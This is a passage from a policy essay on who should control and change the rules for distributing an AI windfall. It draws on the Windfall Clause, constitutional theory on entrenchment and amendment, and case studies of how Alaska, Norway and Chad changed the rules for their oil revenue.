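| Who appoints the decision-makers? | Existing directors | Not settled in October 2026 | Open | The president, from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent |
| Who has reserved seats? | At least two directors from outside the company's board | Not settled in October 2026 | Open | Labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety |
| Who is only consulted? | Nonprofits and community groups | Not settled in October 2026 | Open | Senior minority members of committees, and the labour secretary |
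| Who can change the rules? | The directors, under the attorneys general's conditions | Stockholders must approve the gift | Congress, if a law creates the fund | Congress, by ordinary law |
| Who has no formal say? | The people its grants serve | Everybody except stockholders, in the vote on the gift | People who are not US citizens | People who cannot vote in US elections |

The Foundation has far more money than any of the others today, and its rules give outsiders the least power over spending. The Sanders bill has the most elaborate arrangement of seats on its commission, but those seats control votes in companies, not payments. To let workers or recipients help divide the money, the bill could have the commission propose a yearly budget that Congress would have to accept or reject in public.

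### Should the payments stop at the border?

OpenAI's fund would pay US citizens. The Sanders bill promises payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone in the country. A Filipino nurse on a work visa in Ohio would get nothing from OpenAI's fund but might use a clinic that the Sanders fund paid for. A data labeller in Nairobi or a farmer in Malawi would receive nothing from either.

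Besides Americans' claims as taxpayers and voters, there are good practical arguments for a national fund. Voters can punish Congress for wasting the proceeds. A programme that sends every voter a cheque is also likely to last longer than one that sends money abroad, as the recent American cuts to Gavi and the Green Climate Fund suggest. Other governments can also invest in AI for their own people. Britain started a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026, though its purpose is to support start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens a dividend.

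Few countries have an AI company worth taxing, which weakens this case. Malawi, for example, would collect nothing from a law identical to the Sanders bill.

The bill's appeal to humanity's collective knowledge supports a Kenyan's claim as much as an American's. Its defenders can reasonably answer that Congress is responsible for Americans first, but that is a different argument from the bill's, and it would justify taxing any profitable industry.

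Some of the cost would also fall on foreigners. A Norwegian or Japanese pension fund with shares in an American AI company would have its stake halved, and its members would receive no dividend from the US government.

A national fund might also make it harder to share the gains more widely later. Once Americans own half of the industry, an Indian tax on AI profits would reduce their payments from the fund, giving American politicians a new reason to fight it. The same would be true of a Windfall Clause that sent part of the profits to the world's poor. This is a reason to settle foreigners' share when the fund begins, before voters get used to the full payment.

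That share need not be large to matter. If the fund really paid out $350 billion a year, giving up a tenth of it would cost each American about $100. Divided among the poorest tenth of humanity, that tenth would come to about $43 each, or 6% of the farmer's income if she lives on $700 a year. But Congress could take the money away in the next budget, and she could not vote against the members who did so.

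## When should distribution rules be fixed, and when left open to change?

The founders of an American fund could try to entrench a share for the world's poorest people, which means making the rule that sets it harder to change than an ordinary decision. This would help protect the share from cuts in later budgets, but it would also make the founders' mistakes harder to correct.

Rules are easier to agree on early, because firms have less reason to resist a costly rule before anyone knows which of them will earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues want people to negotiate while economic conditions are still "calm", before some actors are very rich and others resentful. They also favour small early payments, partly because people are more likely to argue on the merits when little money is at stake. Fixing the rules also reassures both firms and recipients. A firm that signs at 20% knows nobody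 will raise its rate to 60% once the profits arrive, and a farmer in Malawi who can count on ten years of payments can plan around them.

However, early drafters know the least about how to spend the money. In the Clause's worked example, a firm signs in about 2019 and first owes a windfall donation in 2060. If a vaccine has ended malaria by then, a charter that reserves half the money for bed nets would waste that half. The adults of 2060 may also have a better claim to decide, since they will live with the results and many of the drafters will be dead.

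### Why well-meaning people break promises

A government can have a reason to break a promise even if it wants only the best for its citizens, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice. People can foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan today is one that the planner will want to abandon later. Limiting policymakers' discretion can therefore lead to better results, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains.

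A windfall distributor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it promises the farmer $60 a year for ten years, and she borrows money to plant fruit trees that take five years to bear. In the third year a cyclone hits Bangladesh, where each dollar would now do twice as much good. If the distributor considers only that year, it should move her money there. But a disaster happens somewhere almost every year, and once farmers learn that the distributor moves money this way, they will stop planting trees and the payments will do less good everywhere.

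A binding rule can still respond to events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers choose the responses in advance. For example, a charter could reserve a tenth of each year's money for disasters and protect the rest.

Firms that sign a Windfall Clause may face a similar temptation during the race to build transformative AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack ask whether firms would want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. In their model, firms can gain speed by giving up safety. The fastest firm wins, but the more safety it gave up, the more likely it is that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A Clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take fewer risks.

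Suppose a leading firm values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5, and a donated dollar at 60 cents. With a lead of a certain size, it would run a 60% risk of disaster if there were no Clause, for an expected payoff of 0.4. If every firm had promised to donate all its winnings, the leader would choose full safety and get 0.6. The best promise for the leader would be to donate about 71% of the winnings, which is just enough to make full safety worthwhile and gives it 0.71. The leader would therefore like to weaken a strong early promise, but would rather keep it than have none.

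Bova, Müller and Harack find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the Clause mid-race, and they call it highly credible. The main exception is a firm so far ahead that it can win without giving up any safety. It would get 1 without the Clause but only 0.6 after promising everything, so it would leave if it could.

The result gives less reason to expect the winner to keep its promise after the race. Once a firm has won safely, the danger that made the promise worthwhile has passed, and the firm compares keeping everything (1) with paying what it promised (0.6). The model does not solve this problem or include renegotiation. It also assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm considering leaving has to compare the Clause with no Clause at all.

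Later changes to the spending rules could also drive firms away. If a new board spent the money in ways the leader valued at 30 cents per donated dollar instead of 60, a full donation would give the leader 0.3, less than the 0.4 it would get with no Clause. Firms can therefore reasonably ask for some fixed limits on spending before they sign.

### How many people should have to agree to a change?

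In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock answered this question by looking for the voting rule with the lowest total of two costs. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* starts from a person choosing a rule before she knows which decisions will follow. The first cost is what she expects to lose when others outvote her. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and according to *The Rule of Unanimity* it disappears only when everyone must consent. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, which rises with the share of the group that must agree. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives this as the reason to accept less than unanimity.

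Requiring unanimity works especially badly for a windfall distributor. Even if each of 20 board members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a good change, all 20 would accept it only about 36% of the time. Moving money from one group to another also leaves the first group worse off, which gives it a strong reason to refuse. Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Range and Extent of Collective Action* that people would be unlikely to all agree on how much income to redistribute.

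An invented example shows how the trade-off works. A spending plan is worth 10 if people's needs stay the same and 4 if they shift, with even odds. When needs shift, a warranted change passes with probability *q* and restores the value to 10. With probability *p*, a narrow group captures the process for changing the rules and leaves a plan worth only 2. Without capture, the plan is worth 7 + 3*q* on average, so its expected value is:

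(1 − *p*)(7 + 3*q*) + 2*p*

| Rule for changing the plan | Chance of capture (*p*) | Chance that a warranted change passes (*q*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Simple majority | 0.3 | 1 | 7.60 |
| Two-thirds majority | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8.12 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0.1 | 7.30 |

A two-thirds rule ranks first here, but other plausible numbers would change the ranking. A simple majority would rank first if its chance of capture were below about 23%. The chance that needs will shift matters just as much. If it were below about 25%, unanimity would be best, because there would seldom be anything to fix, and if it were above about 74%, a simple majority would be best. Drafters should therefore make the plan easier to change if they expect the world to change more.

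The example also overstates the value of the unchangeable plan by assuming that nobody can capture it. In practice, a narrow group can take over a board by controlling appointments, and if the rules can never change, nobody can remove that group. A 10% chance of this would cut the plan's value from 7 to 6.5.

### Changing the spending and changing who decides

The harm from capture depends on what the captors can change. If they can only redirect a year's spending, the next board can reverse it. Suppose capture then leaves a plan worth 5 instead of 2. A simple majority now scores 8.5 and two-thirds scores 8.42, so the simple majority is better. But captors who can choose the next board can also prevent anyone from undoing the damage. This is a good reason to let a simple majority change the spending but require more agreement to change who decides.

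A group can keep all its seats and still lose influence. Suppose recipients hold 7 of the 20 seats on a board, and major decisions need two-thirds of the board, or 14 votes. The other 13 members need at least one recipient's vote to pass a major decision. If those members then add four seats for their allies, a major decision needs 16 of 24 votes. The others now have 17, so the recipients have lost their veto. A charter should therefore protect a group's share of the votes, and treat any change in the board's size as a change in who decides.

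### Can one generation bind the next?

The best-known argument against permanent rules is in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it while alive but may not control it after they die. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and eight months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time. People live longer now, so the same calculation would probably give a term of more than 30 years.

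Jefferson argued that letting a law expire is much easier than repealing it, so the power to repeal does not give later generations enough control. The people cannot easily assemble, their representatives may be corrupt or unrepresentative, and factions can block a change that most people want. A two-thirds rule makes repeal even harder, since just over a third of a board can keep an old rule in place.

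If Jefferson's limit on debts applied to private promises, a promise made under the Clause in 2019 would expire in 2038, 22 years before the first windfall donation. But Jefferson was worried about people who borrow money, spend it on themselves and leave their children to repay it. Under the Clause, the costs fall on shareholders who could have known about the promise, and the benefits go to later generations. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to rules about who sits on the distributor's board than to the promise to pay.

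*Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) reproduces extracts from Madison's reply. Madison feared that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions that might not otherwise exist. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would lapse unless a legislature renewed them in time, and people would fight over what replaced them. He also argued that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. If the people of 2060 give up part of their payments to build a lasting fund, the people of 2100 can fairly accept some conditions on how they spend it, such as using only the investment returns.

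Madison also thought that people who do not object to an established law tacitly consent to it. This argument is weak when applied to a windfall fund, because the farmer cannot tacitly consent to the charter of a fund she has never heard of.

### What makes constitutions last?

Jefferson's number is close to the typical lifespan of a constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they counted 792 constitutional systems that began between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

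Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution often ends because a leader wants to do something it forbids. If the constitution is easy enough to amend, the leader may work within it. Otherwise, the leader may ignore or replace it, as President Getúlio Vargas did in Brazil in 1937, when the constitution barred his re-election the next year. A windfall charter that cannot be lawfully amended could likewise give a powerful firm or government an excuse to abandon it.

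Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second-oldest still in force, after the United States'. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) credit its survival largely to flexibility. Norwegians have amended it 316 times, in 67 different years. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a parliament chosen at a later election must approve it by a two-thirds majority. This gives voters time to notice a power grab and remove the people behind it. The other two features that Ginsburg and Melton associate with long life are detailed rules and broad participation in making them. People who helped write a rule are more likely to defend it.

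These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to write inclusive, flexible constitutions. A bad constitution can also last because the people it harms have no power, so a long life doesn't prove that a constitution is good. Replacing a constitution doesn't always change who rules, either. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, mostly under authoritarian governments. The evidence supports giving a fund some workable way to amend its charter, but it doesn't show whether an amendment should require 60% or 75% of the votes.

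### Tools for revising the rules

Drafters can set different amendment thresholds for different rules, which lawyers call tiered entrenchment. Ginsburg and Melton give the example of Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which requires approval from 75% of the legislature for any amendment, and also a referendum for certain clauses. The most common loophole is an unprotected amendment rule. If a simple majority can lower a two-thirds threshold, it can then change the rules that threshold protected. Drafters may also give themselves the strongest protection. Fiji's 2013 constitution made it impossible to change the provisions that give immunity to people involved in the country's coups.

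A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. This removes the advantage that Jefferson saw in old laws, but it may give the same advantage to the rule's opponents. If renewal needs two-thirds of the board, just over a third can end the rule by voting no. The consequences of expiry matter more than the date. The firm's delegates will have a much stronger reason to block renewal if unspent money goes back to the firm than if it goes into savings. Sunset clauses also tend to be less effective when the people who benefit from a rule have organised to keep it. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire after 2010, but Congress extended them and then made most of them permanent.

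A scheduled review is milder, because the rule stays in force unless the reviewers change it. Every 20 years, New York asks its voters whether they want a convention to revise the state constitution. They said no in 1997 and again, by a wide margin, in 2017. Scheduled reviews at least force people to consider changing the rule, but a review can easily become a formality if the board under review chooses the reviewers and can ignore their report.

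Automatic triggers change the terms without a new vote. The Clause's profit bands already work this way, since nobody has to approve the move to a higher rate. But people may manipulate the number that sets off the trigger, or that number may stop measuring what matters. For example, a firm could be worth many trillions of dollars while reinvesting so heavily that it reports little profit. Triggers for seats have a further problem, because a firm that would lose several seats as soon as its profit passed 1% of world output would have a strong reason to report 0.99%.

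Paying in stages lets a distributor learn from small sums and limits how much it can lose at once, but the recipient bears the risk that later payments never arrive. Suppose a farmer is due $600 in ten yearly payments of $60, and after each payment there is a 10% chance that somebody diverts the rest for good. On average, she will receive about $390. Staged payments also give power to whoever can stop the next one, such as the donors who replenish the Global Fund every three years. For small cash grants, a single payment may be safer.

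Rotation keeps any one group from holding a seat for too long. Conner notes that Jefferson and Thomas Paine disliked the US Constitution partly because it dropped the rule that members of Congress could serve only three years in any six. If a nine-member board with three-year terms replaces three members each year, a group must win at least two rounds of appointments to gain a majority. But members who leave after three years may know less than the permanent staff, who can then steer them. Training and overlapping terms reduce this problem but do not remove it.

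A charter can also let a group start as advisers and gain votes later. Current members may accept this more readily than an immediate loss of power, and the newcomers get time to learn the work. But the promised votes may come slowly or never, because the people who have to approve them would lose influence. Norway's constitution, for example, at first gave the vote mainly to property owners and civil servants. Men over 25 who did not receive social benefits gained it in 1898, tax-paying women in 1907, and everyone over 25 in 1913, nearly a century after the constitution began. A windfall charter could instead give advisers their votes on a set date unless a supermajority objects.

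None of these tools covers every case. When a charitable purpose fails completely, a court may have to redirect the money, and governments have rewritten the rules of their oil funds when they wanted cash.

### Are reviews every few years fast enough for AI?

Elkins and colleagues argue that the best level of flexibility for a constitution depends partly on how fast technology changes. A rigid one may work well when change is slow but badly when it is fast. They point out that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph.

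Five years could be too long for a windfall fund's board to go between meetings. If a firm's profit as a share of world output doubled every year, it would rise from 0.1% to 1% in about three years and four months, so the entire change could happen between two meetings. At 20% growth a year, the same rise would take almost 13 years. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that profits would ever rise quickly through this range, but AI wealth has since grown fast enough that this assumption looks risky. A restructuring and a high valuation, rather than profit, left the OpenAI Foundation's small group of directors with far more to give away than they had a year earlier.

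Holding more votes on who decides gives people more chances to capture the process. If each vote carries a 10% chance of capture, five yearly votes carry a 41% chance of at least one capture. Spending still needs frequent review, which is less risky because a bad year's grants do limited harm. For board seats, triggers agreed in advance can allow changes within months without reopening the whole argument, and full reviews can be much rarer.

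### A sample schedule

The schedule below combines several of these tools. A 20-member board runs the fund. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people, chosen by lottery with quotas for income, elects some of the board's members. Scientific academies in several countries nominate the experts, and the assembly confirms them. The board needs 11 votes to approve spending and 14 to change the charter. A charter change must then get 14 votes again from the next board, after new appointments, as in Norway.

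| Stage | What starts it | Firms' seats | Experts' seats | Assembly's seats | Who divides the money among regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a windfall | The first firm signs | 7 | 7 | 6 | The board, after answering the assembly's advice in public |
| During a windfall | One signatory's profit averages at least 1% of world output over two years | 2 | 7 | 11 | The assembly |
| After a windfall | No signatory has exceeded 1% for three years, or 20 years have passed since the second stage began | 0 | 7 | 13 | The assembly |

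Before a windfall, the firms can block changes to the charter because the other 13 members are one vote short of the number needed to pass them. This gives the firms a reason to sign. They don't have a majority on spending decisions. The assembly's members can also learn the work while the sums are relatively small.

In the Clause's worked example, the second stage would begin when yearly profit reached about $2.7 trillion. The firms would lose five seats and their veto, but they would keep the right to inspect the accounts and to sue if the board broke the spending limits they had agreed to. The assembly would gain a majority on the board, and its advice on dividing the money would become binding. A representative of people not yet born would gain the right to sue the board if it spent more than the saving rule allowed.

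In the third stage, the firms would lose their last two seats, and the assembly's delegates would need only one expert's support to change the charter, so the experts could block a change only if they all opposed it. If profits rose again, the firms would pay more but would not get their seats back. Every 20 years, the assembly would vote on whether to rewrite the charter from scratch.

In the schedule's first stage, firms and experts together have 14 votes, enough to cancel the later stages before they begin. Any change to the schedule should therefore also need a majority of the assembly. An outside auditor should decide when a firm has reached a trigger, and if the firm withholds its accounts for six months, the next stage should begin anyway. To give firms less reason to stay just below 1%, the charter could move one seat from the firms to the assembly at each tenth of a percentage point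 from 0.6% to 1%.

A harder problem is that the firm loses its veto just as it becomes rich enough to fight the change in court or ignore it. The drafters could start the second stage at 0.5% of world output instead, when the firm would be easier to sue, but fewer firms might sign.

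## What happened when Alaska, Norway and Chad changed the rules for oil money?

Oil wealth has already let several governments break their own promises about sharing or saving the money. Alaska, Norway and Chad each set rules for their oil money before most of it arrived, and each later changed some of them. The three differed in who could change a rule alone and who could block the change.

### Alaska put its savings in the constitution

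Oil made Alaska rich within about a decade. The state's whole budget was $124 million in 1969, and in the 1981 fiscal year the state received $3.7 billion from petroleum. In 1976, before most of that money arrived, voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into the fund, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* reports that the amendment passed by 75,588 votes to 38,518, and that putting the fund in the constitution helped keep the legislature from spending it without another vote of the people.

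The dividend, a yearly payment to residents, has no such protection. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and the governor to keep control of spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for the income the fund earns. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) quotes two House committee chairs who wanted future legislatures to have "the maximum flexibility" with the earnings, for example by adding them to the principal or paying a dividend.

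Alaska's first dividend law, in 1980, favoured long-term residents. Each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so a newcomer would get $50 and someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050. Two residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

Alaska had argued that long-time residents deserved more for what they had contributed. The Court held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose for a state, since the same reasoning could justify charging newcomers higher taxes or university fees. During the debate on the law, one Alaskan legislator had argued that the state could not have built the oil pipeline without newcomers' skills and money. Anyone who wants to divide an AI windfall according to past contributions would face a similar argument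 about whose contributions count.

The state also argued that its plan would make residents more patient. Under equal payments, a growing population would shrink each person's share, so residents might press for quick, risky returns before more people arrived. If payments rose with each year of residence, they would have more reason to wait. The Court was willing to assume that this might work for future years, but it saw no reason to pay people more for having lived in Alaska during the 21 years before the law existed.

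The legislature then paid every eligible resident the same amount, starting with $1,000 in 1982. Its formula adds up the fund's net income over five years and takes 21% of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income. Half of that goes to dividends.

### The vote that politicians lost

By 1999 oil revenue had fallen, and Alaska's leaders wanted to use some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to balance the budget. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) put a plan for doing this to an advisory vote. The plan promised at least $1,700 per person in 1999 and again in 2000, then about $1,340 a year, rising with the value of the fund. Half of each year's payment from the fund would go to dividends, and public services would have priority for the rest.

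The wording strongly favored the plan. Before reaching the question, voters read that the plan would preserve the dividend, protect the principal and introduce no income tax. The governor and most legislators supported it, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Voters rejected it by 83.25% to 16.75%, on a turnout of 41.7% (Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (1999)).

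The result was not binding, but no politician cut the dividend for the next 17 years. Many people concluded that a payment to everyone would be safe because everyone would defend it.

### How one governor halved the dividend

The collapse in oil prices after 2014 tested that idea. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The state had a $4 billion deficit, and Walker blamed the legislature for passing budgets without a way to pay for them (Alaska Native News). He argued that a smaller dividend now would preserve future dividends (KTOO, *Walker halves dividends, cuts $1.5 billion from budget*, 2016).

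Legislators could have overridden the veto with three-quarters of their 60 votes, so any 16 of them could have saved Walker's cut by siding with him. The legislature met that July but did not vote on an override.

Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators then sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to send fund income to dividends automatically, without a yearly budget vote that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. It found no sign that the amendment's drafters or the voters of 1976 had intended such a large change, and it ruled that the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" do. Governments had followed the dividend formula for more than three decades, but it was an ordinary law and so could not force a later legislature to pay.

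In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited how much the state could take from the fund each year for dividends and public services combined. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, falling to 5% from July 2021. This makes the state's income steadier than when it depended on each year's profits. But the Alaska Department of Law warned the governor in *SB 26* (2018) that the limit was only a guide, since a future legislature could still spend more.

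The new law left the old dividend formula in place, so both now apply to the same money. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the 5% draw came to almost $4 billion. A dividend under the old formula would have used $2.37 billion, or 59% of it, and left the state with a deficit of about $1.54 billion, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026). Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full amount, about $3,650 per person. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, and a committee of six legislators negotiated the final figure (Juneau Independent).

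Alaskans received $1,200 in October 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That included a $200 energy relief payment, which came from unexpectedly high oil prices. The remaining $1,000 was the dividend itself, the same amount as in 2025. Sabbatini reports that this was the lowest since 1982 after inflation.

### Why was such a popular payment cut?

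The dividend's popularity had protected it when people voted on it alone, but in an ordinary election they choose a legislator who also has views on schools, fishing and taxes. The Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) noted that Walker's veto was the first cut in the dividend's history and went against the usual lesson from Alaska, that political forces would protect the payment once it existed. Those forces did keep the dividend in existence, and even Walker presented his cut as a way to save it.

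The veto also favours people who want a smaller dividend, because a governor can reduce a budget item but not increase it. Walker needed only 16 legislators on his side to cut the dividend, but Dunleavy, who wanted a much larger one, needed a majority in both chambers. Dunleavy proposed the formula dividend in all eight of his budgets. Paying it in 2026 would have meant drawing on the state's main reserve, which requires a three-quarters vote, and a leading House member said there were not enough votes (Juneau Independent).

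Alaska had no state income tax or general sales tax in 2016, so cutting the dividend was one of the few quick ways to close a large budget gap. A cut costs every resident the same amount, which is a much bigger share of a poor family's income. Keithley, a campaigner for the full dividend, estimates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026. The shortfall of $2,700 per person would come to $10,800 for a family of four, which is 27% of income for a family earning $40,000 and under 3% for one earning $400,000. Wealthy residents, who would pay the most under an income tax, therefore have good reason to prefer a dividend cut.

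The 1999 plan seems generous in hindsight. It offered about $1,340 a year, well over $2,000 in today's money, and the payment would have grown with the fund. But voters who distrusted it had reason to, because the 2017 ruling means its "guarantee" would have been no more binding than the formula.

Only a constitutional amendment could give Alaskans a dependable dividend. The governor's proposals included one for a "50/50" dividend, which would split the yearly draw equally between residents and public services (Alaska Office of Management and Budget, February 2026). Half of a $4 billion draw would pay each recipient nearly $3,000. It would also cost about $1.3 billion a year more than the $1,000 dividend did, and the state would have to cover the difference through taxes or cuts.

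Because the principal is protected, the legislature may spend only the earnings, which sit in a separate reserve account. The Legislative Finance Division estimated a 33% chance that this account would be too small to cover the full 5% draw at some point in ten years, although the whole fund was worth nearly $85 billion in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive has suggested a fund on Alaska's model for AI wealth. Anyone designing such a fund would need to decide whether the constitution or charter should protect the payments as well as the savings, and what happens when it cannot protect both.

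### Norway relied on agreement between parties

Norway created its oil fund, now formally the Government Pension Fund Global, by an ordinary law in 1990 and first paid money into it in 1996. The state puts all its net income from oil and gas into the fund, and money leaves only when parliament votes to transfer it to the state budget. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, and the central bank invests the money, all of it abroad. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than a dividend.

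Norway's constitution does not limit how much parliament may take from the oil fund. In 2001 a minority Labour government led by Jens Stoltenberg proposed a guideline that the budget should, over time, use only the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government then put at 4% a year. Most of the other parties accepted it. Parliament endorsed the guideline as policy but did not make it law, so nobody can take a government to court for breaking it.

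The guideline also allows governments to spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and to spread the effect of a sudden change in the fund's value over several years. Spending was above 4% in the guideline's first years and rose above the later limit of 3% during the pandemic in 2020, but it came back down both times.

The government lowered the limit to 3% in 2017 because it expected lower returns. Siv Jensen, the finance minister who proposed the change, led the Progress Party, which had long wanted to spend more oil money and had opposed the original guideline. By then the fund had grown so much that spending was already close to 3% of its value, so the tighter limit forced no immediate cuts, which probably made it much easier to accept. The change still mattered for later budgets. When the fund reached 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) in 2025, each percentage point was worth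 some 200 billion kroner a year, or roughly $3,600 per resident.

The fall in oil prices that led to Walker's veto also hit Norway. In 2016, for the first time, its government took more out of the fund than it paid in. No group of Norwegians had a payment cut in half, partly because Norway's fund is much larger per resident (about three times the size of Alaska's in 2025) and partly because Norway also collects income tax and a high sales tax.

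Norway's electoral system may also help explain why parties follow the guideline. Parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so one party rarely has a majority, and a government usually needs votes from its rivals to pass a budget. A party that abandoned the guideline while in power could expect the next government to do the same. This explanation fits the history well, though wealthy countries with trusted governments may keep their promises for other reasons.

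### The dispute over Norway's ethics rules

Parliament also endorsed ethical guidelines for the fund in 2004. The finance ministry appoints the five members of a Council on Ethics, which investigates companies and recommends excluding those involved in, for example, serious human rights violations or severe environmental damage. The central bank has made the final decision since 2015. People harmed by a company can send the council evidence, but they have no vote on the council and cannot appeal if the bank keeps the shares.

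The war in Gaza put these rules under great pressure. In August 2025, after newspapers reported that the fund owned a stake in an Israeli company that maintained fighter jet engines, the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies. Later that month the central bank excluded five Israeli banks. It also excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar, because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department objected, and an American senator threatened retaliation.

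In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the guidelines. Stoltenberg, by then finance minister, feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, some of which supplied services to Israel. The fund would then no longer follow the world's stock markets broadly, which is the basis of its investment strategy. Parties on the right supported the suspension, but critics on the left objected that it lifted the rules when they were most needed. The argument continued into 2026, and the commission was due to report in October.

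Both sides had a serious point. A fund that follows an index cannot easily drop its biggest companies, but a rule that is waived whenever it affects a large company protects few people.

The more important point for a windfall arrangement is that flexible rules worked best for people who also had political power. Norwegian voters benefit from the spending guideline and can punish a party that overspends. But the ethics rules mostly protect foreigners, such as a Palestinian family whose house has been bulldozed, and they cannot vote in Norway.

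### Chad promised its oil money to the poor

Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world when oil companies planned to drill in its south and build a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. The World Bank lent the two governments only around $93 million of the project's roughly $3.7 billion cost, but the companies wanted the Bank involved as protection against political trouble. The Bank wanted some assurance that President Idriss Déby's government would not waste the oil money or spend it on weapons.

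The result was a law of January 1999, which Chad's parliament passed before the Bank approved the project in 2000. It covered royalties and dividends from the first three oil fields. Out of every $100, the law allotted:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Health, education, rural development, infrastructure, and water and the environment | $72.00 |
| The government's general spending | $13.50 |
| A fund for future generations | $10.00 |
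| The oil-producing region | $4.50 |

The oil revenue passed through an account in London, and a committee in Chad had to approve spending from it. Four of the committee's nine members came from civil society, one each for charities, trade unions, human rights groups and religious communities. The people meant to benefit therefore had far more formal control than Alaskans have over their dividend, though the other five members, who came from the state, could outvote them.

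The arrangement had weaknesses before oil began to flow in 2003. The law did not cover a $25 million bonus that the oil companies paid Chad in 2000, and the government spent several million dollars of it on weapons. The law also left out the companies' income taxes, which grew quickly once the companies recovered their early costs. The committee had too few staff to check projects across a very large country. It reported problems such as overpriced equipment and unfinished buildings, but it could not prosecute anyone.

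By late 2005 the government was short of cash and facing a rebellion. Déby had also just won a referendum that removed the limit on presidential terms. In December parliament, where his party held a large majority, rewrote the law. It abolished the fund for future generations, which held about $36 million, and more than doubled the share the government could spend freely, to 30%. It also added security to the list of priority sectors, so money meant for clinics could pay for soldiers. The four civil society members could refuse individual payments, but they could not stop parliament from changing the law that gave them their seats.

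The World Bank had more leverage. In January 2006 it stopped new lending to Chad, suspended $124 million for existing projects and froze the London account. Déby's government replied in April that it would shut off the oil unless it got the money. Rebels attacked the capital the same month, and the Bank faced pressure to avoid a collapse of the government and a loss of oil supplies. By July the two sides had a new agreement, in which Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on priority programmes. The Bank resumed lending, but the fund for future generations was not restored.

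High oil prices then took away most of the Bank's leverage. Rebels reached the capital again in February 2008, military spending rose, and the Bank concluded that Chad was not keeping the new agreement either. In September 2008 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, and the Bank withdrew. Chad was by then earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, so the repayment took less than a month's oil revenue. In 2009 the Bank's own evaluators concluded that the pipeline had succeeded technically and financially but had failed in its main aim of reducing poverty.

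### How the three compare

| | Alaska | Norway | Chad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What protected the rule | The constitution for the principal, an ordinary law for the dividend | An ordinary law for the fund, agreement between parties for the guideline | An ordinary law and an agreement with the World Bank |
| Who had a seat | Elected legislators and the governor | Parliament, with an appointed council advising on ethics | Officials and four civil society members |
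| Who could enforce it | Courts for the constitution, nobody for the dividend formula | Parliament and voters | The Bank, while Chad needed its loans |
| What happened under pressure | The principal survived, but the dividend fell by half | Spending rose for a time and then fell | The government took the savings and redirected the income |

Alaska's constitution protected the fund's principal. No governor could have halved it, however large the deficit. The amendment's drafters left out the dividend to keep it flexible, and it stayed flexible. This fits the theory that a rule most needs entrenchment when the people who can change it would gain from doing so.

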